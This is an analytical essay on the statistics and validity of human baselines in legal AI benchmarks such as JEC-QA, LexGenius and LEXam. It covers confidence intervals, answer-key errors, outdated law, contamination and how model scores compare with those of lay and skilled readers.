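Every percentage has a smallest total number of answers that could produce it, so finding that total for one score proves little. The sums are better evidence. The lay readers' smallest totals are 45 for knowledge questions and 50 for case questions, which add up to 95, the smallest total that fits their overall score. The skilled readers' totals of 71 and 72 add up to 143, which is also the smallest that fits their overall score, and the numbers of right answers add up too.

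The scores on single-answer questions also fit. Lay readers got 20 out of 26 knowledge questions and 15 out of 24 case questions, or 35 out of 50. Skilled readers got 33 out of 38 case questions and 58 out of 69 overall, which leaves 25 out of 31 for knowledge questions. That rounds to 80.65 per cent, but the paper prints 80.64, so one of the twelve human figures is off by one in the last digit. Subtraction also gives scores that the paper doesn't report for questions with several right answers, about 58 per cent for lay readers and about 78 per cent for skilled readers.

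The counts are still only reconstructed, since multiples of them fit equally well. But the overall score rules out uneven combinations, such as 90 knowledge questions and 50 case questions, which would have produced 66.43 per cent.

The counts also suggest that the readers' questions were not a simple random sample. Knowledge questions make up 37 per cent of JEC-QA but about 49 per cent of the human answers, which is unlikely in a random draw. Weighting the two question types by their share of the benchmark lowers the lay score from 64.2 to 62.9 per cent and raises the skilled score from 81.1 to 82.0 per cent, so the expertise gap grows from 16.9 to 19.2 points.

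### How wide the intervals are

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. For a gap between two groups with scores *p₁* and *p₂* and numbers of answers *n₁* and *n₂*, the standard error is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap. On case questions, the standard error is 8.2 points, so the interval runs 16 points either way from 27. The table uses the smallest counts that fit. For the single scores it uses Wilson's method, a variant that works better with small samples.

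| Percentage or points | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, all questions | 64 | 54 to 73 |
| Skilled readers, all questions | 81 | 74 to 87 |
| Lay-model gap, all questions | 36 | 26 to 45 |
| Expertise gap, all questions | 17 | 5 to 28 |
| Expertise gap, knowledge questions | 6 | −10 to 23 |
| Expertise gap, case questions | 27 | 11 to 43 |
| Case gap minus knowledge gap | 20 | −3 to 43 |

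The lay readers' lead over the 2019 models is far too large to be sampling error. The lawyers' lead on case questions is also fairly unlikely to be sampling error, but it could be anywhere from modest to very large. On knowledge questions, the data are compatible with lawyers being 23 points better than lay readers or 10 points worse.

The last row matters most for the argument about retrieval. Zhong and colleagues explained why lawyers' advantage was much larger on case questions, but the interval for that difference barely includes zero. The difference is probably real, since most of the interval lies well above zero, though it is weak support for a detailed theory of its cause. The ratio between the two gaps (4.2 in the published scores) is close to meaningless because the smaller gap could be zero.

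If the true counts are twice as large, the intervals shrink by a factor of about 1.4. The interval for the difference between the gaps is then 4 to 37 points, which excludes zero, but the interval for the knowledge gap is still −5 to 18 points. Distinguishing a 6-point knowledge gap from chance would have required about seven times the smallest counts.

### Many answers from few people

These intervals treat every answer as independent, as if 95 lay readers had each answered one question. But the 95 answers came from five people, and a careful reader tends to do well across questions, so the answers contain less information about lay readers in general than one answer from each of 95 people would.

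The size of the effect depends on how much people differ. If *k* people give *n* answers between them, in equal shares, and their true abilities have a standard deviation of *σ*, the variance of the average score is

σ²/k + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/n.

More questions reduce only the second term. Suppose, as a moderate guess, that lay readers' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error on the lay score is then about 10 points either way with 95 people, 13 with five, and 22 with one. With only one person, the researcher couldn't estimate *σ*, and so couldn't tell from the data that the margin was wider.

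If the smallest count, 71, is the true number of knowledge questions the skilled readers answered, then either one lawyer answered all of them or several lawyers answered unequal numbers, because 71 is prime.

Shared questions cause a similar problem. If five readers all answered the same 19 questions, an unusually easy set would raise all five scores. But if lawyers and lay readers answer the same questions, an easy set raises both groups' scores and affects the gap between them less. The two groups in JEC-QA seem to have given different numbers of answers, so it is unclear how much their questions overlapped.

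LexGenius has many more answers but also depends on few people. Its six legal professionals seem to have given about 2,700 answers, which would put the margin of error on their average of 87.78 per cent at only 1.2 points if they did not differ in ability. If professionals' abilities have a standard deviation of just 5 points, the margin is about 4. Even ignoring those differences, the margin for a single ability is about 5.5 points at that average and nearly 7 at the professionals' lower score on variations in court procedure. DeepSeek-V3's two-point lead on that ability could easily be chance.

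Liu and colleagues also report the same score for the professionals, 89.14 per cent, in legal understanding, legal reasoning and legal application. This may be a coincidence, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

### How many readers would be enough

The human test in *LEXam* used only 30 questions, so its scores are imprecise. The student answered 18 correctly (60 per cent), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 42 to 75 per cent. The jurist answered 24 correctly (80 per cent), with an interval of 63 to 90 per cent. The 20-point gap between them has an interval of −3 to 43 points.

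If both answered the same 30 questions, a paired test would be more sensitive, because it uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. The jurist's lead would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if the student got no question right that the jurist got wrong, but a single such question would make it non-significant. Even a significant result would apply only to these two people.

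Researchers can calculate the necessary sample before they start. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between *p₁* and *p₂*, each group has to give about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. For scores of 70 and 80 per cent, that comes to 290 per group. With 30 answers each, a test can reliably detect only a gap of around 30 points.

The requirement rises when each person answers many questions. The next table again assumes a standard deviation of 10 points between people in the same group.

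| Questions per person | People in each group | Answers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | 44 | 440 |
| 30 | 25 | 750 |
| 100 | 19 | 1,900 |

Each group would need about 16 people even with unlimited questions, so longer tests cannot make up for having only two lawyers in a study.

Showing that one gap is 10 points larger than another takes about four times as many answers in total as showing a single 10-point gap, because the comparison involves four scores instead of two and each one adds error. JEC-QA's claim about case and knowledge questions compares two gaps, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference between them would take about 2,300 independent answers. The smallest answer counts that fit the reported scores total 238.

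Expert time is the obvious obstacle. A JEC-QA question with its full set of passages takes about 17 minutes to read, so 25 lawyers answering 30 questions each would spend over 210 hours reading, and the lay readers would need the same amount of time. Having 44 people answer ten questions each would cut this to about 125 hours per group, although finding 44 lawyers may be harder than finding 25.

Open questions also take time to mark. The three jurists who marked 50 model answers for *LEXam* spent about ten hours each, or 12 minutes per answer. At that speed, one jurist would need more than 500 hours to mark a single model's answers to all 2,541 test questions. Having GPT-4o mark the answers of all the models cost about 100 US dollars. This difference helps explain why human tests stay small while the number of models keeps growing.

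### Mistakes in the answer key

Testing more readers reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the answer key. If the key lists the wrong option for a question, every reader who knows the law loses the point.

Suppose a share *e* of four-option questions have the wrong option marked as right. A reader whose true accuracy is *a* earns credit on the correctly keyed questions and, now and then, for a mistake that happens to match a mistake in the key. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the reader's score is

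(1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/3.

If one in ten answers in the key is wrong, a perfect reader scores 90 per cent, an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time scores 81.3 per cent, and a lay reader who is right 60 per cent of the time scores 55.3 per cent. The expert loses nearly nine points and the lay reader nearly five, so a true gap of 30 points is measured as 26.

An ambiguous question causes a similar error if two answers are defensible and the key accepts only one. Even carefully written exams can contain unusable questions. The jurists working on *LEXam* replaced one of their 50 randomly chosen questions because they doubted it gave enough information to be answered.

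On the smallest counts, JEC-QA's lawyers disagreed with the key 27 times in 143 answers. If 5 per cent of the keys were wrong, about seven of those 27 disagreements would be errors in the key. The 5 per cent rate is only illustrative, but it is plausible for a benchmark that took most of its questions from practice websites. If the researchers published the 27 disagreements, another lawyer working at the pace of the Swiss jurists could recheck them all in under six hours.

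In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, a widely used general benchmark with a section on professional law, and estimated that 6.49 per cent of the benchmark's questions contain an error. The rate varied by subject and reached 57 per cent among the virology questions they examined, so the average is a poor guide to the law section.

Official keys are safer, but errors can enter when researchers copy them. *JBE-QA* (Cao, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,464 true-or-false statements drawn from ten years of Japanese bar exam papers. The Ministry of Justice publishes the papers as PDF files, and the programs that extracted the text sometimes attached the wrong answer to a statement. Cao and colleagues reviewed the data by hand to correct these mismatches. They also dropped 52 questions that didn't fit the true-or-false format, 46 of them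 on criminal law.

One way to look for errors is to check the questions that everybody gets wrong, but some of those are just hard. In JBE-QA, all 26 models gave the wrong answer on a statement about a man who lives alone and burns down his own house for the insurance money. According to the key, he is guilty of arson of an uninhabited building belonging to another person. The key is correct because Japanese courts treat a building as uninhabited if only the offender lives in it, and Article 115 of the Penal Code treats an insured house as another person's property. A checker without legal training could easily have changed the key, since the man lives in the house and owns it.

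Because of these problems, a skilled human's score is a poor ceiling for models. A lawyer who scores 81 per cent has lost points to their own mistakes and to any mistakes in the answer key, and only the lawyer's mistakes leave room for a model to do better at law. JEC-QA's models also trained on about 21,000 questions with keys from the same sources as the test questions. If a source website repeatedly got a rule wrong, a model could learn the error and earn points that a competent lawyer would lose.

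### When the law changes

Cao and colleagues warn that JBE-QA's answer key stays the same when Japan revises a law, so answers that were correct may no longer match the law in force.

In China, this problem may have affected the JEC-QA human test. The exam questions date from 2009 to 2017, and in October 2017 the General Provisions of the Civil Law extended the ordinary time limit for bringing a civil claim from two years to three. If the benchmark includes an older question about that limit, its answer key was out of date when the lawyers took the test, and a lawyer who applied current law would have been marked wrong.

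The passages could have made this worse. The counselling book in JEC-QA's library is named after the qualification exam that replaced the old judicial exam in 2018, so it is probably newer than any of the official questions. A reader could then have seen a passage with the new rule while the answer key followed the old one. Zhong and colleagues describe removing duplicate questions but mention no check for outdated ones.

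A much larger change came on 1 January 2021, when China's Civil Code replaced nine earlier laws, including those on contracts, property, marriage and inheritance. The Code kept much of their content but reversed some rules, including the one for loan guarantees when the contract doesn't specify the kind of guarantee. Under Article 19 of the old Guarantee Law, the lender could demand the money from the guarantor as soon as the borrower defaulted. Under Article 686 of the Civil Code, the lender normally has to pursue the borrower in court or arbitration first. A lawyer who correctly applied today's law to an old exam question on this point would be marked wrong under the original answer key.

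For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected all 306 Chinese national statutes and found 424 distinct versions. They point out that two earlier Chinese benchmarks often ask about a statute without giving a date. In their tests, leading models frequently cited provisions that were invented or no longer in force. An outdated answer key could therefore favour models over practising lawyers, since a model may reproduce an old rule from its training data while a lawyer applies the current one.

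Test designers can account for changes in the law by dating each question and supplying the law as it stood on that date. This works well for a test with passages. In a closed-book test, dated questions would require lawyers to remember outdated rules, and their scores would fall for reasons unrelated to their skill.

### Choosing questions by how people did

Benchmark builders sometimes use human answers to decide which questions to keep. They may drop questions on which experts disagree, because the answer key is probably unreliable, or questions that lay people answer correctly, because they seem too easy. Both rules are sensible ways to make a test for models hard and reliable, but they also select for a gap between expert and lay scores.

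Suppose a benchmark builder has a large pool of equally difficult questions, each of which an expert has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly and a lay person a 40 per cent chance. The builder keeps a question only if two experts both get it right and at most one of three lay people does. On the questions kept, those experts score 100 per cent by definition and the lay people average 22 per cent, an apparent gap of 78 points. If new experts and lay people answered the same questions, they would average 70 and 40 per cent, a gap of 30 points.

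Real questions differ in difficulty, so the filter would also select some that really are easier for experts and harder for everyone else. A new panel would then show a gap between 30 and 78 points. The builder can measure that gap only by testing people who had no part in choosing the questions.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, contains only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

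LexGenius uses a milder filter. Two master's students in law independently rated each question from 1 to 5 for legal accuracy, sound reasoning, wording, fit with the ability it was meant to test, and whether it had a single right answer. A third student stepped in when they disagreed strongly. Liu and colleagues kept a question only if its average rating was at least 4 and its total score ranked in the top 500.

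Filtering by the students' ratings favours questions with one clear answer, and the researchers also had a language model rewrite exam questions that originally had several, so the professionals' 87.78 per cent applies to unusually clear-cut legal problems. The filter doesn't guarantee them a high score, because nobody dropped a question for the reason that lawyers had failed it. The score also depends on the students having approved the right answers. Where six legal professionals disagree with an answer key that master's students checked, the professionals may sometimes be right.

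### How often researchers report any of this

Most benchmarks have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. They recorded a human baseline in 146 cases and none in 305. These counts add up to 451, six more than the number of articles, but the share with a baseline is about a third using either total. Only 16 per cent of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

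The review has some error of its own. Two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, and their agreement across all questions was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Whether an article contains a human baseline is probably one of the easier questions to agree on.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models. Their checklist covers a baseline's design, participant recruitment, analysis and reporting. JEC-QA describes its human test in three sentences, which would leave most of the checklist blank.

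Some standards are much less demanding. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark 5 points for mentioning human performance in passing, 10 for giving a figure, and the full 15 for also explaining how the researchers obtained it. The explanation should include whether the people were average or expert, but it doesn't have to include how many there were. JEC-QA could reasonably get all 15 points, since it says who the readers were and what they read.

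Bean and colleagues provide a checklist that is stricter on statistics. They ask researchers to report the sample size, justify that it is large enough, and estimate the uncertainty of every main score. But the sample size here is the number of questions in the benchmark, so a benchmark with 26,365 questions could easily meet the requirement even if its human scores came from 238 answers. Researchers would have to apply the same rule separately to the human test.

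*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models know about chemistry and biology, requires researchers with a human baseline to report how many people took part, how they recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the models' test. Researchers without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. They must also provide and justify another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

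Legal benchmarks could adopt these rules almost unchanged, with two additions: the date of the law on which the answer key is based, and a list of the questions on which skilled readers disputed the key. Both take little work to add after the test. The list would be especially useful because other lawyers could look for errors in the disputed questions first, instead of rechecking thousands of answers.

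## Setting a new model's score beside an old human score

The latest JEC-QA scores come from *LegalOne*, a February 2026 article that introduced three models trained on Chinese legal text and tested them alongside larger general-purpose ones. Kimi-K2-thinking, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, had the highest overall score. The table sets some of these scores beside the 2019 human figures for all questions.

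| Accuracy on JEC-QA (%) | Knowledge questions | Case questions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 69.49 | 61.19 | 65.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.88 | 61.04 | 64.46 |
| LegalOne-8B | 63.19 | 61.52 | 62.36 |
| GPT-5 | 60.88 | 57.83 | 59.35 |
| GPT-4o | 46.27 | 38.18 | 42.23 |
| Unskilled readers, 2019 | 71.11 | 58.00 | 64.56 |
| Skilled readers, 2019 | 77.46 | 84.72 | 81.09 |

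On these numbers, the best models have caught up with the lay readers but are about 16 points behind the lawyers. *LegalOne* doesn't make this comparison, and its results include no human scores. The human scores come from an article written more than six years earlier, and the two tests may have differed in several ways.

The scores are also too old to cover most of the models released in 2026. Around June, Wizwand's *SOTA Legal Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that collects published results, still had Kimi-K2-thinking in first place. It had 15 results for JEC-QA, the same as the number of models in *LegalOne*, so all of them probably came from that paper. *ChJGBench* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark from November, tests how well models write court judgments, so JEC-QA's human baselines cannot be used for it.

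### What a fair comparison requires

A human score doesn't expire just because it is old. The lawyers of 2019 would still be a useful comparison for a model tested today if five things were true:

- The people and the model answered the same questions, or random samples from the same pool.
- They had the same evidence.
- The same scoring rule applied to both, and both knew equally well how many options to tick.
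- The answer key was the same, and was correct under the law that each was supposed to apply.
- The label on the human score describes the people who took the test.

JEC-QA's original comparison met the conditions on evidence and labelling. It also used the same scoring rule for people and models, although the people may have known which questions had a single answer. Nobody outside the project can check whether the questions given to people were a fair sample.

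The answer key is the condition that takes the most work to check. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) started with 240 questions on civil and criminal law from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams and dropped two that were damaged in extraction. For each of the other 238, it took the right answer and the governing provision from two independent commercial solution manuals, then checked them against the official database of laws. JEC-QA has about a hundred times as many questions, so checking all of them this way would be a large project, but a sample of a few hundred would be manageable.

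### How lay readers became "all test takers"

Some people will know JEC-QA's human figures from *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a much broader benchmark of 8,062 questions from exams written for people, such as university admission tests and maths competitions. (Its first author, Wanjun Zhong of Microsoft, is a different person from JEC-QA's first author, Haoxi Zhong.) *AGIEval* includes 1,000 knowledge questions and 1,000 case questions from JEC-QA, and reports "average" and "top" human performance for every exam.

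| Human accuracy (%) | Group in JEC-QA | Score in JEC-QA | Score in AGIEval | Label in AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Unskilled readers | 71.11 | 71 | Average |
| Case questions | Unskilled readers | 58.00 | 58 | Average |
| Knowledge questions | Skilled readers | 77.46 | 78 | Top |
| Case questions | Skilled readers | 84.72 | 85 | Top |

The article attributes these scores to the JEC-QA publication, and they match it apart from one rounding error. But the caption of the article's first figure defines the average as "the average performance of all test takers" and the top score on the lawyers' exam as that of the top 10 per cent. Both descriptions are wrong, because the "average" group had no legal experience and the "top" group consisted of people with legal jobs, whatever their exam results. The 10 per cent may have come from JEC-QA's estimate of the pass rate.

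The "average" label looks doubtful given the exam's own rules. A candidate who earned 64 per cent of the 450 multiple-choice points would have had about 289 points, and would have needed only 71 of the 150 written points to reach the pass mark of 360. If the average candidate did that well on the multiple-choice section, it would be surprising that only about one in seven passed.

The models in *AGIEval* also took a closed-book test, while the people took an open-book one. Its JEC-QA knowledge questions average 146 tokens and its case questions 213. In JEC-QA, a question and its four options average about 105 words, and a full set of retrieved passages adds about 4,200, so the models' prompts were far too short to include the passages.

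GPT-4, the best of the models, scored 33.4 per cent on knowledge questions and 31.1 on case questions. With five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 41.3 and 37.4. On knowledge questions, even with the examples, it was about 30 points behind lay people who could look at legal texts. Someone relying on the caption would mistake their score for the average candidate's. Nobody knows how the lay people would have done without the texts.

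Version 1.1 of AGIEval later changed the scoring as well, allowing only one right answer per question, although many JEC-QA questions originally had several. Even if the human figures were correctly labelled, they would be the wrong ones to use with this version. On single-answer questions, the lay readers scored 76.92 per cent on knowledge questions and 62.50 per cent on case questions, while the skilled readers scored 80.64 and 86.84 per cent. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, has a prompt for AGIEval that asks for a single letter. If someone used such a prompt with the original version, the model would get every question with several right answers wrong, however well it knew the law.

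### The same human score with and without the text

Comparing a model's score with a human score depends on what material each had to work from. AGIEval tested models on English questions from the SAT, the US university admission test, both with and without the reading passage. It put the same human scores, 66 for the average test taker and 94 for the top 1 per cent, beside both sets of results.

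| GPT-4's accuracy on SAT English (%) | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88.8 | 51.0 |
| No examples, reasoning first | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Five examples | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Five examples, reasoning first | 85.9 | 62.6 |

In the first row, GPT-4 scores 23 points above the human average with the passage and 15 points below it without the passage. Only the comparison with the passage makes sense, because real SAT candidates can read the passage. For JEC-QA, AGIEval has only the equivalent of the right-hand column.

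The prompt also mattered when the passage was missing. Adding five examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 51.0 to 63.6, close to the human score of 66, though the examples couldn't have supplied the missing text.

Even the comparison with the passage is rough, because 66 is the average candidate's SAT score as a percentage of the maximum score, not the share of questions people got right. The lowest possible SAT score is 400 out of 1,600, so a person who got everything wrong would still have 25 on this scale. The same 66 and 94 appear beside the maths questions. According to the article, its human figures are a useful approximation but don't represent the full range of test takers' skills.

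### What the 2026 test leaves open

*LegalOne* gives two settings for its tests, moderate randomness in the models' answers and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Neither the paper nor its project page states whether the models received passages, which JEC-QA questions they answered, or how the paper scored questions with several right answers.

The models probably answered without being given any legal texts. The researchers wanted their own models to work that way, since real users rarely provide such texts, and had another model rewrite the training examples to remove references to outside material. But a full set of JEC-QA passages would probably have fitted within the token limit, so the settings don't rule out that the models were given them.

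Supplying a model with text could change its scores a great deal. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) tested small Qwen3 models with and without retrieval on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks that includes knowledge questions and case analysis.

| Accuracy on LawBench (%) | Knowledge, no retrieval | Knowledge, retrieval | Case analysis, no retrieval | Case analysis, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
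| 0.6 billion parameters | 23.4 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 32.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 41.4 | 72.4 | 33.6 | 64.8 |
| 4 billion | 21.6 | 83.2 | 11.2 | 44.8 |

The middle model gained 31 points on both tasks, nearly twice the gap between Kimi-K2-thinking and JEC-QA's skilled readers. Better use of legal rules may not explain all of such a gain, because retrieved text can contain a similar question with its answer. Without retrieval, the largest model scored lower than the middle one, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required form, and the retrieved text may have helped with that. Kimi-K2-thinking is also far larger and has presumably memorised more law, so it would probably gain less from retrieval. Still, if the 2026 models were given no passages, their scores likely understate how well they could do under the lay readers' conditions.

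### What could move the scores without any change in ability

The questions and scoring rule determine which human figures to use. If *LegalOne* used exact-set scoring on all questions, the table at the start of this section applies, and Kimi-K2-thinking is level with the lay readers. If it used only single-answer questions, the lay readers' average is 69.71, and Kimi-K2-thinking is four points behind them. If it gave partial credit, JEC-QA has no comparable human figure. In the Japanese benchmark by Cao and colleagues, the questions are true-or-false statements and random guessing gets half of them right, so a score of 65 there would be much less impressive.

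The averaging method has a smaller effect, but it is enough to change the ranking when scores are this close. *LegalOne* gives the two question types equal weight, although 63 per cent of JEC-QA's questions are case questions.

| Overall accuracy (%) | Equal weights | Weighted by JEC-QA's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.5 | 63.6 |
| Unskilled readers | 64.6 | 62.9 |
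| Skilled readers | 81.1 | 82.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.1 points below the lay readers with equal weights and 0.7 points above them with JEC-QA's mix. Comparing its equal-weight average with the published lay score of 64.21 also puts it slightly ahead, but that comparison mixes two methods. These differences are all too small to mean anything, because the lay score has a margin of error of about ten points. Someone could still easily use one of them to claim in a headline that a model had "overtaken" lay readers.

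Outdated answers in the key are a bigger problem for a model tested in 2026 than they were for the human readers. They took the test before China's Civil Code came into force in 2021, when the key was closer to current law. *LegalOne*'s training material favours legal documents from the past five years and provisions still in force. A model that learned this material well would lose points wherever the key is based on an older rule. If 5 per cent of the answers were out of date, a model that was right about current law 70 per cent of the time would score about 67 per cent.

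The same answer key favours a model whose legal knowledge is out of date. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025), which tested models including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, found that outdated legal knowledge was a recurring source of errors.

### Questions the models may have seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions, perhaps with their answers. A contaminated model can answer from memory without reasoning through the question or even knowing the legal rule.

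JEC-QA's questions could have entered models' training data from several sources. Most of them came from public websites for exam candidates. AGIEval didn't have access to the official test set, so it re-released the first 1,000 questions of each type from the training set. Another copy of the case questions, *agieval-jec-qa-ca*, is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

How much contamination would it take to matter? Suppose a model would get a share *a* of questions right without having seen any of them, and has memorised the answers to a random share *s*. Its score is then

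a + s(1 − a),

because memorising an answer helps only on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent would have to memorise 30 per cent of the answers to score 65. If its true accuracy was 60 per cent, 12.5 per cent would be enough.

A question can be online without a model having memorised it. GPT-4 got only about a third of AGIEval's JEC-QA questions right in 2023, although the training set they came from was already public. Newer models train on more data and may remember more of it, but their improvement could also be genuine.

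LegalOne-8B is an example of how hard this is to untangle. Qwen3-8B, the ordinary model of the same size, averaged 44.61 on JEC-QA, and LegalOne-8B reached 62.36. The researchers started from the base version of Qwen3 and measured the effect of each stage of training. Training on worked legal examples alone gave a score of 52.56, and training on a large body of legal text first raised this to 56.37. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers, added the last six points.

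Part of the reinforcement learning used multiple-choice questions generated from legal documents, with 16 options each. The model may have learned more law, become better at multiple-choice questions, or seen some of JEC-QA's questions in its training text. The researchers removed near-duplicate documents from that text but don't mention removing benchmark questions. LegalOne-8B also beat Qwen3-8B by 11 points on LexEval, a broader Chinese legal benchmark, so memorised JEC-QA answers are unlikely to be the full explanation.

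New questions are the best protection against contamination. Liu and colleagues chose recent material for LexGenius to reduce the risk of leaks. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) uses China's university entrance exam because its question writers spend two months each year in a sealed environment. Vals AI, a company that tests models, keeps its CaseLaw v2 questions private and bases them on court decisions issued after the models' training data ends. Models scored almost 90 per cent on the previous version, but none scored above 80 per cent on the new one. The new questions were also deliberately harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination.

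But replacing the questions makes the old human scores unusable, because people and models would no longer have answered the same ones. A benchmark builder who wants both new questions and a human baseline has to test people again each time, or use real candidates' results on each year's exam.

### What "human level" can mean here

In early 2026, the best model tested on JEC-QA scored about the same as a small group of lay readers had scored in 2019 with retrieved passages, and about 16 points lower than a small group of people with legal jobs. Calling this "human level" leaves out which people were tested and what materials they had.

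The models trail the lawyers much more clearly on case questions than on knowledge questions. Kimi-K2-thinking scored 69.49 per cent on knowledge questions, which is within the skilled readers' margin of error of about 66 to 86 per cent, calculated from the smallest counts that fit their score. On case questions, that range is about 75 to 91 per cent, and no model in *LegalOne* scored above 62. All 15 models and the lay readers did worse on case questions than on knowledge questions, while the skilled readers did better. The 23-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the legal professionals in LexGenius also suggests that the models available at the start of 2026 were behind lawyers on Chinese exam questions, though it can't show whether later models still are.

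The scores don't show that any model matched the average candidate for China's legal profession, because JEC-QA never tested a representative group of candidates. They also don't show that a model reads legal texts as well as a lay person, because the 2026 models may have had no passages to read during the test.

In that case, equal scores would reflect very different abilities. The lay readers worked out answers from unfamiliar pages, while the models recalled the law or the questions. A person with no legal experience would probably score well below 64 per cent without the pages, so a model that scored 65 per cent from memory would know far more law than the lay readers did. It might still be worse than they were at applying a rule it had just been shown.

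A new test could settle part of this without recruiting anyone. JEC-QA describes its search method in enough detail for another team to build something close to it and give the retrieved passages to a current model. The team could then score single-answer questions and the full mix separately, as JEC-QA did for people. It could also run the same questions without the passages to see how many the model answers correctly on its own. The team still couldn't use exactly the questions people answered unless the original researchers published the list.

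## Does matching skilled readers make a model trustworthy?

If a model answers exam questions as accurately as lawyers do, it is tempting to conclude that people can rely on it as they would on a lawyer. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The model matches lawyers on the exam questions.
2. The exam questions represent legal work.
3. The model's mistakes are no worse than a lawyer's and no harder to spot.

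A benchmark with a skilled baseline directly tests only the first premise. On JEC-QA, that premise was still false in early 2026, when the best model scored about 16 points below the lawyers. A newer model may have closed that gap since, but the other two premises would still need separate evidence.

### Three models sit a Polish exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership must already have passed a professional legal exam and have at least five years' experience. They take a test of 50 multiple-choice questions, write a judgment on a set case in two hours, and attend an interview. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the first two parts of the 2025 exam.

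The team ran the models after the human candidates had finished. They did not know the questions in advance, kept to the official time limits and submitted the models' first answers without corrections. The models could search statutes, commentary and earlier rulings, while the candidates worked from memory. The official examiners marked the answers.

The researchers had first tried several search methods on 249 questions from past exams. GPT-4.1 scored 77.9 per cent closed-book and 88.4 per cent with the most elaborate method, so they used that method in the real exam. In that exam GPT-4.1 scored only 74 per cent, two points above its closed-book score on the same questions. The examiners had expected more than 90 per cent. The new questions may have been harder, and with only 50 of them, chance could also have affected the result. Choosing the method that did best on the old questions also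 tends to inflate its score on them.

| | Multiple choice, 2025 (%) | Judgment, marked by examiners (out of 100) | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 70 | 8 | 85 |

(Claude ran out of time after 30 questions, of which it got 20 right.)

A judgment needed 50 points to pass, and a fundamental error meant failure whatever the total. All three models scored below 50 and made fundamental errors. The multiple-choice scores did not predict the written scores well, since Bielik was four points behind GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice part and 29 behind on the written part.

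The examiners gave every model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1 cited only provisions already mentioned in the case description, added earlier rulings that did not fit, and discussed a legal problem that was not in the case. Claude cited articles that do not exist. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding.

GPT-4o had the official marking criteria and a correct legal analysis, yet it gave each model 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. Its language marks were close to the examiners' for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but it gave Bielik 8 out of 10, while the examiners gave it 3. Such generous marking is also a reason for caution about the Greek and Taiwanese exam results, because models marked the models' answers there too.

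The judgments also looked right at first, even to the examiners. One examiner said GPT-4.1's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully." A lay reader could miss the problem even after reading carefully.

Each model wrote one judgment on one case, and newer models may well pass. But these three correctly answered most of the knowledge questions they attempted and still did not write an acceptable judgment, so the second premise needs its own test.

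### Clients leave things out

Exam questions also differ from legal work because someone with legal training has already gathered all the relevant facts, put them in a sensible order and left out most of the rest. People without a lawyer often omit relevant facts or bury them in a long story. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks therefore measure the upper limit of a model's performance.

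*LexPilot* (2026) reports a small test of such omissions. Eight law majors and eight other undergraduates read about Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote requests for legal advice from memory. The law majors included 86.6 per cent of the details that experts considered essential, compared with 68.1 per cent for the others. Real clients know their own cases better than these students did, but they may still not know which details matter.

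In JEC-QA's question about Bob, the answer depends on the exact dates of his birth and the theft. A parent asking for advice might write only that their son is 16. A model that got the exam question right would then have to ask for the dates, and JEC-QA doesn't test whether it would.

Lou and Shin also altered 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam by adding typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. The typing errors came every two to four words, which is more often than in most people's writing. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point.

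### Two readers at 80 per cent

Equal scores can hide different mistakes. Suppose a lawyer and a model answer the same ten questions and each get eight right.

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They miss the same two questions | 8 | 0 | 2 |
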